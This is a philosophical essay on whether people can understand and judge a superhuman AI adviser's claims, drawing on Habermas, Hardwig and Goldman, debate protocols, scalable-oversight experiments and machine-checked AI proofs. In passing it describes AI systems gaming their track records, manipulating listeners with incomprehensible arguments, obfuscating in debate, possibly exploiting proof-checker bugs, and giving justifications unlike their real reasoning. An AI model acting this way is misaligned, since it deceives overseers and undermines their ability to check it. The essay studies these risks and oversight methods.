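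Habermas adapted this account of understanding from the British philosopher Michael Dummett, who proposed that understanding a sentence means knowing when one would be justified in asserting it. Dummett was objecting to the common view that people understand a sentence when they know what would have to be the case for it to be true. He pointed out that for many sentences nobody could ever find out whether this is the case, even where people know what would justify asserting them. For Habermas, to understand a prediction that rain will spoil the holiday, the hearer has to know both what would make it true and under what conditions the speaker could have convincing reasons for it. He extended the idea from assertions to promises, orders and confessions.

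The theory supports a stronger conclusion about the dam than premise 2 does. The members know what it would mean for the dam to fail. But if no human can understand the reasons for expecting it to fail, the members may not know under what conditions the adviser could have convincing reasons. In that case they have not understood the adviser's claim, let alone judged it, and their yes has no definite content.

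This is hard to believe. A bright twelve-year-old can understand Fermat's last theorem, according to which two cubes of positive whole numbers never add up to another cube, and the same is true of every higher power. Mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove it, and she could not follow a page of the proof.

Habermas can avoid this problem because he sometimes stated the thesis more loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a 1986 version in which the hearer needs to know only "the kinds of reasons" a speaker could provide. The child knows that a proof would establish the theorem and that a single counterexample would refute it. Likewise, the members know that water can undermine a dam and that engineers measure pressure to find out whether it is doing so. On this looser reading they understand the adviser well enough, but knowing what kind of reason would count is much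 less than grasping the reason. The theory of meaning is therefore plausible on the looser reading but no longer supports premise 2. It supports the premise only on the strict reading, which has the absurd result that the child does not understand the theorem.

The stronger conclusion still holds for some claims. Suppose the adviser reports that the pressure readings have a property that no human language has a word for, and that the adviser cannot define in terms people know. The members can repeat the report, but they don't even know what kind of thing would count for or against it.

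Joseph Heath objects to extending Dummett's account from assertions to other speech acts. The account is appealing partly because it can explain how people understand sentences they have never heard before, by working out what would justify the whole from the parts and the rules for combining them. The force of a warning or a promise has no such structure, since nobody builds a warning out of smaller warnings. *What is a Validity Claim?* (Heath 1998) also argues that rightness and sincerity would each need their own logic to play the part that truth plays for assertions. But words keep their meanings from one use to another, which seems to require a single logic and therefore a single validity claim. For example, the members can reason that if the dam is unsafe they should close the reservoir, that it is unsafe, and that they should therefore close it. This inference moves from a question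 of fact to a question of what to do, and it is hard to see how it could if each had a separate logic.

If Heath is right that people can understand a request without knowing what would justify it, the members fully understand the adviser's recommendation to close the reservoir, because they know what closing it would involve. But in a review with the same title as Heath's 2001 book, *Communicative Action and Rational Choice*, Wright points out that Heath keeps the reasons-based account for assertions. Heath's objection therefore doesn't show that the members understand the statement that the dam is likely to fail, which is an assertion. They count as understanding it only on the looser reading of Habermas's thesis.

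### Relying on other people's reasons

Without the theory of meaning, premise 2 has to be defended as a claim about what it takes to judge something. John Hardwig gave the best-known reason for rejecting it. He believed that relativity physics was correct, but after struggling unsuccessfully with first-year calculus, he suspected that he could never follow the evidence, however long he tried. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), he argued that such a belief is rational if the believer has good reasons to think that someone else has good reasons for it. Otherwise, the more a culture knew, the less rational its members' beliefs would be, since each member could check a smaller share of that knowledge.

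Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's main example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, which reported 47 events picked out from more than two million photographs. About fifty physicists had spent perhaps fifty person-years collecting the data. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. If people had to grasp the reasons for a claim before taking a position on it, these physicists could not have accepted or rejected their own results.

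So the members can have a reason to accept the adviser's claim without understanding the reasons for it. But Hardwig's account gives them much less power to reject it. A layman can raise an objection, perhaps even a devastating one, but only someone with the expert's knowledge can tell whether it is any good. Hardwig concluded that "the final court of rational appeal belongs solely to one party". The layman may have to accept that his objection fails even though it still seems good to him.

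The layman can still refuse to defer by arguing, for instance, that the expert is lying, has money at stake, or won't admit a mistake. Hardwig noticed that such accusations matter more between laymen and experts than among experts, who can test a biased colleague's arguments for themselves. In Habermas's discourse, a hearer's objection has not been answered as long as she still finds it good. But under Hardwig's rule, she withdraws it on the authority of the speaker she was objecting to. She has largely lost the ability to reject the adviser's claims about the dam on their merits, though she can still question its trustworthiness.

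Hardwig thought that a layman's reasons for trusting an expert show only that the expert knows what she is talking about, and are not evidence that what she says is true. Almassi (2007) argues in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* that we can keep Hardwig's point about how much people depend on experts, and avoid its paradoxes, by dropping his claim that laypeople believe many things without evidence. That seems right. If an adviser has been correct about forty other dams, its warning that this one will fail is evidence, because it raises the probability that the dam will fail.

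Habermas is closer to Hardwig than premise 2 suggests, because in his account most hearers rely on the speaker's warranty that she could give reasons, and never ask for them. But those reasons must be ones that would stand up to the hearer's criticism. When a layman cannot criticise a physicist's reasons, another physicist can do it for him, but no human being can do this when the gap is extreme. This suggests revising the premise so that the hearer need not grasp the reasons, but somebody other than the speaker must be able to test either the reasons or the speaker's reliability.

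### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) discusses a version of the problem of how to test the reliability of a speaker whose reasoning one cannot judge. In his version, a novice has to choose between two human experts who disagree. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people who assess expertise, signs of interest or bias, and past track records. All five apply differently when there is one superhuman speaker and no rival of similar ability.

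Even a novice who cannot follow a debate can notice when one expert rebuts every point the other makes and is never rebutted. That expert probably knows more. Goldman warned that quickness and polish are poor signs of expertise, because a speaker can acquire them without knowing the subject. The members learn very little even from the adviser's rebuttals, because the adviser could out-argue every engineer in the city whether or not the dam was sound.

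The value of agreement depends on how the second expert came to agree. Suppose the adviser warns about nine in ten of the dams that would fail and one in ten of those that would not. A warning is then nine times as likely for a dam that would fail as for one that would not, so it raises a 50% chance of failure to 90%. The same warning from a second, equally accurate adviser whose mistakes were independent of the first's would raise it to almost 99%. But if the second adviser is a copy that always repeats the first, it would agree whether or not the dam would fail, and the figure stays at 90%. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. In general, a second opinion adds something only if its holder is more likely to share the first expert's belief when it is true than when it is false. Two AI systems that learned from much the same data may make many of the same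 mistakes. Human hydrologists who endorse the adviser because of its reputation provide no evidence beyond that reputation.

Goldman also treats degrees and professional licences as a form of agreement, because examiners certify people who have mastered the methods and facts the examiners consider basic. The city's hydrologists could test the adviser on everything they know, which would expose an incompetent system. But their tests would not cover the reasoning that goes beyond their own knowledge, and the case for closure depends on that reasoning.

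A novice can use evidence of bias without knowing the subject. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Similarly, the members can ask who built the adviser and who would profit from an empty reservoir. But looking for financial interests would not uncover an unintended aim that the system had picked up in training.

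Goldman thought that track records may be a novice's best evidence. He called a statement esoteric when ordinary people could not tell whether it was true. In 2000, the statement that there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130 was esoteric, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to check it by looking up. Someone who keeps getting such things right must have a method, even if nobody else understands it. Luck is an especially poor explanation when there were thousands of possible answers, as when a doctor picks a medicine that works. The novice does not need to follow any reasoning to judge a track record, so this can work for a superhuman speaker too.

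Still, an adviser can build a record only from claims that can later be checked. If the assembly closes the reservoir in response to a warning, nobody learns whether the dam would have failed. Rost (2026) generalises this problem in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, a paper on political authority. An agent far more capable than the people who judge it may change their circumstances so much that they can't tell how things would have gone without it. It may also foresee and shape the measures they use to assess its record. An adviser acting in good faith would not shape those measures, but the members needed the record to help them judge whether it was acting in good faith. Forty correct warnings about ordinary dams also give them little reason to trust a warning about a kind of failure that has never happened before.

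If there were several superhuman advisers whose errors were independent, their debates and their agreement would become informative again. With only one, people would have to rely mainly on a record they can check.

### Opaque and incomprehensible reasoning

Premise 3 is true of only some of the reasoning that people cannot follow. Reasoning is opaque if it is hidden or people lack the tools to interpret it, and incomprehensible if they could not follow it even with full access. Rost illustrates opacity with COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It was only a simple statistical model, but its developer kept the workings secret. A 200-page legal judgment is also hard to follow, but it is neither opaque nor incomprehensible, because a diligent enough reader can get through it.

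A defendant would struggle to dispute an opaque score, but someone could change that by publishing the model, so his complaint is against the developer or the court. Premise 3 is true only if the reasoning is incomprehensible rather than just undisclosed.

Rost expects a superhuman agent's reasoning to be usually incomprehensible to people, because its advantage comes from mental operations they cannot perform. If it had to reason in ways they could follow, it would lose that advantage. This overlooks the difference between finding an argument and following one. People may be able to check the justification for some conclusions that only a superhuman mind could reach, though Rost could reply that many conclusions will have no such justification. He grants that his assessment would change substantially if opacity turned out to be the only obstacle.

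People can understand some of a speaker's reasons without understanding them all. Suppose the adviser's argument has twelve necessary steps, and only the ninth is beyond everyone. The members can inspect the mine workings, and the surveyor can check the maps. If she finds that the adviser has put the mine half a mile from where it is, the argument fails, whatever the ninth step contains. This would not prove the dam safe, but it would give the members a good reason to reject the argument. To accept the conclusion on the strength of the argument, they would need to understand all twelve steps. People who understand only part of an argument can therefore be in a position to say no long before they can say yes, although Habermas speaks of a yes-or-no position as if people gained both answers together.

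A group may also be able to handle an argument that is beyond each of its members. If the case had ten thousand steps, and for each step there was a hydrologist who could check it, the hydrologists together could answer for the case even though none of them grasped all of it. Hardwig suggested that perhaps none of his physicists could say "I know", although together they could say "we know". A step is incomprehensible to the community only if nobody could follow it even after people had broken it up and shared out the parts.

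People can also learn. An extreme gap is one that the weaker hearer cannot close even with time and help, so premise 3 is true almost by definition, and the remaining dispute is about how often such gaps occur. Hearers find it hard to tell whether they face one. A student who has failed for a year to follow a proof does not know whether she needs another year or would never manage it. Anyone who declares reasoning incomprehensible to someone therefore ought to have tried quite hard to explain it first.

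### Failed understanding

The first half of premise 4 is wrong as stated, because a hearer who defers to a speaker with a good record has a reason to do so. A defender can revise it to say that the hearer's assent comes from something other than the reasons for the claim itself. This leaves open whether a speaker who relies on that kind of assent acts strategically.

A reputation that speaker and hearer can both discuss is quite unlike a threat, although Habermas's analysis of bare demands might suggest otherwise. The man who puts out his cigarette under threat and the members who trust the adviser's record both have reasons that come from outside what the speaker said. But the threat gives the man no reason to think that he ought not to smoke, whereas the record gives the members a reason to think that the dam will fail. They would stop believing that it will fail if they discovered that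 somebody had faked the record.

The larger problem with premise 4 is that Habermas defines the types of action by what the participants are trying to do. A teacher might explain long division to a boy who nods although he has understood nothing. Her action is still not strategic, because she wanted him to understand how it works, not just to nod.

It is less clear that the exchange is communicative. It meets one of Habermas's definitions if the teacher and the boy are both pursuing illocutionary aims. But another definition requires people to coordinate their plans on the basis of "communicatively achieved agreement", and these two have achieved none. The translator's introduction to Habermas (2001) explains that participants assume each other to be prepared to reach an understanding and able to justify what they say. The teacher wrongly assumed that the boy would understand her explanation,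 but that doesn't mean she had a hidden aim. It seems best to treat failed understanding as distinct from both reaching an understanding and acting strategically. If the teacher notices the failure, she can try again, or at least stop supposing that the boy agrees with her.

A defender of the argument can answer that the teacher hopes to succeed, while the adviser knows that it will not. A man who gives his reasons in Portuguese to a listener he knows speaks no Portuguese is not trying to convince her. If he continues because her polite nodding will get him what he wants, the nodding is his aim. An adviser that presents the incomprehensible ninth step to win votes by impressing the members with its rigour is doing the same, even if every sentence is true and the dam really will fail. The members cannot object to this aim because they don't know about it. Habermas wrote that the hearer "can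 take no position at all" on such undeclared aims.

This is a good reply, but it applies only to a speaker who relies on the show. The adviser could instead tell the members that the ninth step is beyond them and ask them to trust it because of its record. It would then be claiming to be reliable about dams, and the members can examine that claim. They might object that the forty dams were all concrete and this one is earth. If they accept the claim, they have come to an understanding with the adviser about whether to rely on it, though not about why the dam will fail. Good faith may require more than this candour, but a speaker who has been candid in this way is not acting strategically merely because its hearers cannot follow its reasoning.

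A failed attempt at genuine exchange can become strategic afterwards. Habermas observed that when a side effect of someone's words is likely to look intended, the speaker has to explain it, deny it or apologise, or else the others will feel deceived. Speakers plausibly have a similar duty when they receive agreement they have not earned. Suppose a surgeon explains the risks of an operation and the patient signs the consent form. If the surgeon then realises that the patient understood none of it and files the form anyway, she begins to act strategically, even though her explanation was honest.

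### The argument that survives

With these repairs, the argument runs as follows:

1. An exchange about whether to accept a claim is communicative only if the hearer can say yes or no for reasons.
2. These may be reasons for the claim itself or reasons to trust the speaker on claims of that kind, but somebody other than the speaker must be able to test them.
3. Across an extreme gap, some claims allow neither. At least one necessary step is beyond all human hearers, even together, and they have no adequate independent way to test the speaker's reliability on such claims.
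4. On these claims, speaker and hearer cannot reach an understanding. A speaker who knows this and still treats the hearer's yes as agreement acts strategically, while one who does not know it has only failed.

This version of the argument no longer covers every exchange with a superhuman speaker. It excludes opaque reasoning that somebody could make understandable, and arguments that are merely too long or too fast for their listeners, including all those in the persuasion experiments. It also excludes the reservoir case, provided the forty dams in the adviser's record are similar enough to this one.

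The argument would apply to the reservoir case if the adviser foresaw a kind of failure that had never occurred and that no human could derive. It would also apply to a warning about harm that will appear only after everyone who could have checked the warning is dead, if the speaker's record on nearer events provides little evidence about such distant ones.

The argument is probably strongest for claims about what is right. Suppose the adviser announces that the city is morally obliged to sacrifice the farms, for reasons that no human being could follow. People will never be able to confirm this by observation, the way they could confirm the eclipse prediction. Habermas's account also creates a further obstacle, since it holds that a norm is right because the people it affects could accept it in a discourse under ideal conditions. A justification that no human being could ever follow therefore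 cannot make the norm right, unless those conditions include powers of reasoning that no human being has.

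## Checking an argument one could not have found

The number 8633 is the product of two primes. Finding them by trying each prime in turn, starting from 2, takes twenty-four tries, but someone who is told that they are 89 and 97 can confirm it with one multiplication. With larger numbers, the difference is enormous. A laptop can multiply two 300-digit primes in an instant, but nobody has published a way to recover them from the product within a human lifetime on ordinary computers.

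The argument about extreme gaps holds only for claims that no hearer can test, either directly or through the speaker's record. Factoring shows that people may be able to test a claim directly even if they could never have come up with it. A hearer who is told that 8633 is 89 × 97 can check this by multiplying, so the speaker's honesty doesn't matter.

It can be easy to check that something exists but hard to check that it doesn't. If the adviser says that the city could safely keep the reservoir half full, it can give engineers a plan to examine, but it has nothing comparable to show them if it says that no such plan exists. Computer scientists have nevertheless found ways for a weak hearer to check many claims of the second kind, provided she can ask questions.

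### Two balls and a coin

A woman who cannot tell red from green holds two balls that look the same to her. A friend says that one is red and the other green, but she suspects he is teasing. She puts the balls behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them to him and asks whether she did. He can answer correctly every time if the colours differ, but can only guess if the balls are identical. If he is bluffing, his chance of getting 20 answers right in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

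She now has an excellent reason to believe her friend, and she understands that reason completely. She still can't see colour and doesn't know which ball is red. She has learned only that he can tell the balls apart, which he could also do if one of them had a scratch. She also can't easily convince anyone else. If she films the test for her brother, he may suspect that she and her friend agreed on the swaps beforehand.

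The test depends on her tossing a coin to decide whether to swap the balls, because a friend who could predict the swaps would pass even if the balls were identical. The adviser at the reservoir has this sort of advantage over the assembly, since it can predict the members, who cannot predict it. But knowing the members well doesn't help it predict a coin toss. In tests of this kind, a hearer can therefore make up for being predictable by choosing her questions at random.

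### What a weak questioner can establish

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff gave such tests a general form in 1985 and called them interactive proofs. A verifier with limited time questions an untrusted prover of unlimited ability. An honest prover must be able to convince her of any true claim, and no prover may have more than a tiny chance of convincing her of a false one.

In 1990 Adi Shamir worked out which questions people can settle in this way by proving that two classes of yes-or-no questions, IP and PSPACE, are the same. IP contains those that have an interactive proof. PSPACE contains those that a computer could answer, however long it took, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. One such question is whether the player to move in a given position of the board game Hex can force a win. Working through every line of play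 on a large board could take longer than the age of the universe, but a prover who somehow knew the answer could convince a sceptic in a reasonable time.

Shamir built on a method by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan for checking a very long sum. Suppose the prover claims to know the total of some formula over all of the more than a trillion settings of forty on-off switches. The verifier asks how the total depends on the first switch alone, and the prover answers with a short polynomial, such as 2*x*³ + *x* + 1. The verifier checks that its values at 0 (off) and 1 (on) add up to the claimed total. Then she picks one of a million numbers at random, substitutes it for the first switch, and makes the prover defend the polynomial's value at that number by the same method, starting with the second switch.

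If the total was false, the polynomial must be false too. Two different polynomials with no power higher than *x*³ agree at three points at most, so the false polynomial will almost certainly differ from the true one at the random number, and the prover will have another false claim to defend. After forty rounds no switches remain, and the verifier calculates the formula's value once herself. The probability that she accepts a false total is at most 120 in a million.

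The theorem has demanding assumptions. The question must be stated so exactly that a computer could in principle answer it. The verifier must calculate without mistakes, which in practice means relying on a computer. Her choices must be unpredictable, because without randomness the method works only for questions that a short written proof could settle. The theorem also assumes that the prover has unlimited computing power. A real AI system might have established that a claim is true and still be unable to answer the questions that would prove it to her.

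### Two strong speakers and a weak judge

Another way to probe a strong speaker is to set a second one against it, as Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two AI systems, each trained to win, argue for different answers before a human judge.

In the reservoir example, the nurse might be the judge. One system says that the dam will fail and gives its argument in ten parts. The other picks the part it rejects, the first divides that part into ten, and they repeat the process. Four rounds narrow an argument of ten thousand steps to one. That step might be whether the miners' map shows a tunnel under the eastern end of the dam, which the nurse can check by looking at the map. A single adviser could have hidden a false step among the other 9,999. Irving and his colleagues hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie when the opponent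 knows where to look.

"AI Safety via Debate" showed that, with perfect play on both sides, a judge with limited time could correctly answer any question in PSPACE. The judge does not need to make random checks, because the opposing debater looks for errors. In a small first experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It recognised 59.4% of digits from randomly chosen pixels and 88.9% when two debaters chose which pixels to reveal.

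The arrangement may still produce unforced agreement even though neither debater has to be sincere. Habermas faced the same problem with law courts. He first classed court proceedings as strategic action because each party wants to win, but wrote in *The Theory of Communicative Action* that Alexy had persuaded him to treat legal argument as a special case of discourse. A judge who knows that both lawyers care only about winning can still decide for good reasons.

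Beth Barnes and Christiano described a more serious problem in 2020. In their trials, human debaters argued about physics questions, and the dishonest side could build long arguments in which neither side could find the mistake. The same difficulty can arise in a debate about whether a large number is prime. A quick test can show that a 600-digit number is not prime without revealing any of its factors. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors up to its square root into a thousand ranges, and asserts separately that each range contains no factor. If the number is the product of two primes, exactly one of these assertions is false. The honest debater cannot tell which one without factoring the number, so it contests one at random and almost certainly loses.

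In this example the honest debater could show the judge the quick test instead, but many questions have no such test. The judge also cannot simply distrust long arguments in which nobody can find a fault, because many of them are sound.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a fix in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system, the prover, again splits its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability and does not have to find the false one. The prover must then argue that one of these estimates is too high or too low. In the example, the estimator can give the assertion about each range a probability of 99.9%. A prover that does not know where the factor lies cannot show that any single estimate is wrong, but together the estimates imply that about one of the thousand assertions is false.

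The three proved that an honest debater can win under these rules with about as much computing power as its opponent if the argument is stable, meaning that very small changes in the probabilities of its parts would not change the conclusion. An honest prover whose case needed all thousand steps to be certain would therefore have trouble with the same estimates of 99.9%. Long deductions are like this, although there are other ways of checking them.

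### How well debate has worked

Early trials of debate were discouraging. Alicia Parrish and colleagues reported in 2022 that reading a short human-written argument for each of two answers did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Longer exchanges went better in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), in which Julian Michael and colleagues had human debaters argue about stories that the judges could read only in quoted passages. The judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they questioned a single expert who had been told to argue for the wrong answer in half the cases.

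Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two copies of a model could read the story and argued for different answers, while a program marked which of their quotations were genuine. Human judges who could not read the story were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help. Weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. Judges also became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. In the one-sided persuasion experiments, accuracy had fallen as persuasiveness rose, so having an opponent probably matters a great deal.

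These judges mainly lacked information, which is the easiest gap to close, since they could have answered the questions themselves by reading the story. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate more widely, with weaker models judging stronger ones on mathematics, coding and logic as well as reading. On every kind of task, judges did better with debate than with a single adviser arguing for a randomly assigned answer. But when the judges had the same information as the debaters and were only less able, debate was sometimes no better than letting them answer alone. The evidence for debate is therefore weakest when the gap is in reasoning ability, which is the gap that matters most at the reservoir.

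Later experiments are similarly mixed. Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) had AI systems debate disputed factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change before people who often already held strong views. These judges did 4 to 10 percentage points better than people who talked to one AI adviser. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues measured how often a weaker model could successfully oversee a stronger one in four games. Oversight through debate succeeded 51.7% of the time when the models were 400 Elo points apart, a gap at which the better of two chess players scores about 91% of the points. At the same gap, oversight in the other three games succeeded at most 13.5% of the time.

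The usual design also has a flaw. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, point out that experimenters assign one debater the wrong answer, and that earlier work found this makes the debater less persuasive and more likely to concede. The correct answer may therefore have won partly because the debater opposing it argued less well. María Victoria Carro and colleagues avoided this problem in 2025 by letting models choose sides on questions of opinion. The models tended to choose whichever side the judge seemed to favour, even when it contradicted views they had expressed earlier, and the model that spoke second had an advantage.

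### Proofs that a machine can check

In mathematics, the weak judge can be a program such as Lean, once someone has broken the proof into steps so basic that checking them takes no judgement. The aim, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, is "to remove expertise and persuasion from the picture", so Paul the barrister's persuasiveness would not affect the program's result.

The need for such a judge predates current AI systems. Benzmüller (2017), in *Universal Reasoning, Rational Argumentation and Human-Machine Interaction*, recalls that experts could not fully assess Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack cannonballs, until a computer check succeeded. In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. His argument grew to more than 500 pages, and Quanta Magazine dates its formal verification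 to November 2026. By then AI systems were also translating ordinary proofs into a form that Lean can check, a job that used to take experts years.

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved a series of famous conjectures, and people understand some of these machine-checked proofs better than others. On 2 December, Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem, found by an internal version of its model Claude. The problem concerns Hilbert spaces, which have lengths and angles like ordinary space but can have infinitely many dimensions. Rotating an object in ordinary space leaves the axis in place. The problem was whether, similarly, every bounded linear operator on a Hilbert space (roughly, a well-behaved rule for moving all its points) maps some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. Claude found a counterexample, an operator that maps no such subspace into itself.

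Antipov's *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (2026) reports that the paper is five pages long. Its counterexample is harder to check than a pair of factors, because someone still has to prove that the operator maps no such part into itself, which is another claim of absence. The formal version runs to 3,753 lines. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that the auditors rebuilt it separately and ran it through three checking programs in different programming languages. A second checker, like a second expert, is useful because it may not share the first one's mistakes. Within days, the mathematician Cătălin Badea published a step-by-step explanation for human readers.

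The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is about how many times a computer must read its input. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), from PSI, the company that found the proof, compares a quantum computer's probability of answering yes to the value on a dial wired to many switches, one for each bit of the input. According to the theorem, at least one switch noticeably affects the dial unless its value hardly varies. An ordinary computer can therefore read one influential bit after another until the rest hardly matter, then predict the quantum computer's answer. So on yes-or-no questions about random inputs, a quantum computer cannot need exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one.

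PSI's research system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day, and the proof passed Lean. Four specialists who had settled a special case in August then read it and wrote a shorter exposition. They told the company, "Everything is brought together in a rather magical way." Scott Aaronson, who had posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, had not yet understood the proof when he wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). He believed it anyway because it had passed Lean and experts had gone through it and understood it. He adds that he is no longer an expert on his own conjecture.

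OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture has been checked but is not yet understood. Christopher Sogge conjectured in 1991 that a wave can focus very sharply only for a brief time, and that at a typical moment it is far less concentrated than at its peak. OpenAI obtained the proof on 18 October and a Lean version the next day, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*. The key to the proof is a newly constructed differential equation. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI calls its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organise groups to work out what the manuscripts mean.

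The most extreme case is the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's models proved it in November. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the proof takes up more than 250,000 pages. A mathematician reading twenty pages a day would need 34 years to finish it. Until somebody shortens the proof, no individual is likely to follow all of it, but anyone with Lean and enough computing time can check it.

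Ines's neighbours could not tell a sound argument from a flawed one because they caught so few flaws. A checker that catches 999 of every 1,000 flawed arguments would raise the probability that an argument that passes is sound from 50% to 99.9%, regardless of how well the speaker or the audience reasons.

That figure assumes the speaker cannot fool the checker. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that bugs in Lean's core have allowed proofs that 0 = 1. He thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit Lean's remaining weaknesses to prove something false, but he sees no sign that this has happened. When he wrote, nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, though several results without one had failed.

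### Knowing that and seeing why

After twenty rounds, the woman with the two balls knows that they differ but does not see the difference. Similarly, someone who multiplies 89 by 97 knows that these are the factors of 8633. Someone else may notice that 8633 is 16 less than 8649, so it equals 93² − 4², which is (93 − 4) × (93 + 4). She has found the factors without a search and sees why they work. She can use the same method on 9991, which is 100² − 3², to get 97 and 103 at once, whereas the first person has to start a new search.

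Mathematicians want this second kind of knowledge. Aaronson predicts that they will be satisfied with the Riemann proof only when they can explain the ideas and reconstruct them for themselves, which will probably take years. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, spent much of her career working towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of approximate solutions to hard problems. When OpenAI released a machine-checked proof in October, she could not read the paper without AI help. In her first reactions, which appear in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson 2026), she described one of its central constructions as "some alien craziness". She did not doubt the theorem, but she wanted an argument whose point she could see, and she still thought that there might be a proof using a more natural construction.

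Habermas's phrase is about arguments moving people, so a proof has unforced force only for those who follow it. Someone who believes the local smoothing conjecture because of a Lean certificate has not been moved by OpenAI's proof. She has been moved by a different argument, whose premises are that Lean accepts only valid proofs and that Lean accepted this one. She can grasp this argument, ask for evidence of either premise, and give up the belief if either one fails. Only her own judgement of what the certificate shows has moved her, much as with the woman who reads the cancellation notice at the station.

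Unforced force requires the hearer to see why something supports the claim. She can meet this requirement by seeing why a test of the claim is a good one, even if she doesn't see why the claim is true. The woman in the ball example meets it fully, since she understands exactly why a bluffer would have failed. She is not deferring to her friend, because she would accept the result from a known liar. But most people who believe a theorem because Lean checked it have never run the program and couldn't say why its core is trustworthy. They defer to those who have run it, though they don't have to defer to the system that produced the proof.

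This applies to statements of fact, including mathematical ones. A theorem would be true even if nobody ever understood its proof, but on Habermas's account, a norm is right because of reasons that the people it affects could accept. If the assembly hears only that a reliable test has approved the duty to sacrifice the farms, its members still need to see the reasons for that duty.

Even for facts, someone who knows only that a claim is true can do less with it than someone who also knows why. She cannot tell what would follow if the circumstances were slightly different, and she can answer a neighbour's objection only by pointing to the test. If the members had a certificate that the dam will fail given the readings so far, they would know that they should empty the reservoir. They would not know whether pumping out the mine would work instead, as they might if they understood what the groundwater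 was doing. They could ask the adviser about that and request another certificate, but only if they thought of the question.

Partial understanding can be useful. A reader can follow, one influential switch at a time, how the Aaronson-Ambainis theorem limits quantum computers without knowing why such a switch must exist. The machine check covers the part she cannot follow, and she can reason about the rest herself. This is perhaps the most realistic hope for explanation when one speaker reasons far better than the other.

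### What somebody still has to judge

A program can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what people meant. OpenAI's release of 6 October covered 372 open problems, and 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted four days later that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

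The invariant subspace result shows how much a single word can matter. Without "closed", the claim about Claude's operator is false, because every operator on such a space maps some smaller subspace, not necessarily closed, into itself. If "Hilbert space" is replaced with the more general "Banach space", the claim is true but old, since Per Enflo and Charles Read found counterexamples of that kind in the 1980s. The auditors at Go Check Yourself therefore traced each term of the formal statement back to its definition and confirmed that the proof failed when they removed the word "closed".

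Experts can check that a formal statement means what it should if it is short and uses familiar terms. A formal statement about primes in OpenAI's release was nine lines long and used the standard library's definition of the Riemann zeta function. Leech and colleagues judged that this left little room for rigging. "The dam is safe" would be much harder to formalise. Somebody would have to define the rock, the water, the old tunnels and an acceptable margin of error, and the bus driver could not read the result. If the adviser also wrote the definitions, it could produce a flawless proof of the wrong statement. No proof can establish that the pressure readings are accurate, so people would still have to check the gauges.

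Arguments about values pose a different difficulty, because no program can determine which premises people should hold. In the seventeenth century, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz hoped for a universal language in which people could reason about morals much as they do in geometry. Two philosophers who disagreed would sit down at an abacus and say "Let us calculate." Benzmüller observes that logicians have instead produced a growing number of rival systems, and proposes expressing many of them within a single one so that computers can check arguments in each. This could expose a bad inference in an argument about justice, but people who disagree about justice may still reject a premise or the system in which the argument is valid.

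Debate has the same problem. Researchers can say that it helps judges only because they know the right answers to their test questions, and Henselmans and colleagues point out that contested moral questions have no answer key. They instead tested whether a model can defend whatever verdict it reaches. Nine models responded to 200 moral dilemmas. An AI judge identified the kind of argument each model had used and asked the model the standard critical questions for that kind, such as whether an analogy holds. Two AI judges then scored the replies, and the researchers reviewed the cases where the judges disagreed about whether a defence had failed.

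The models mostly defended themselves well, though the test showed that some contradicted themselves or relied on false premises. However, every model whose reasoning the judges could examine used one kind of argument in its reasoning and another in its answer for at least a fifth of the dilemmas. A model's public defence may therefore be sound without being the reason for its verdict. Opposite verdicts can also score equally well, because a case for saving the most lives and a case for never breaking a promise can both withstand every critical question.

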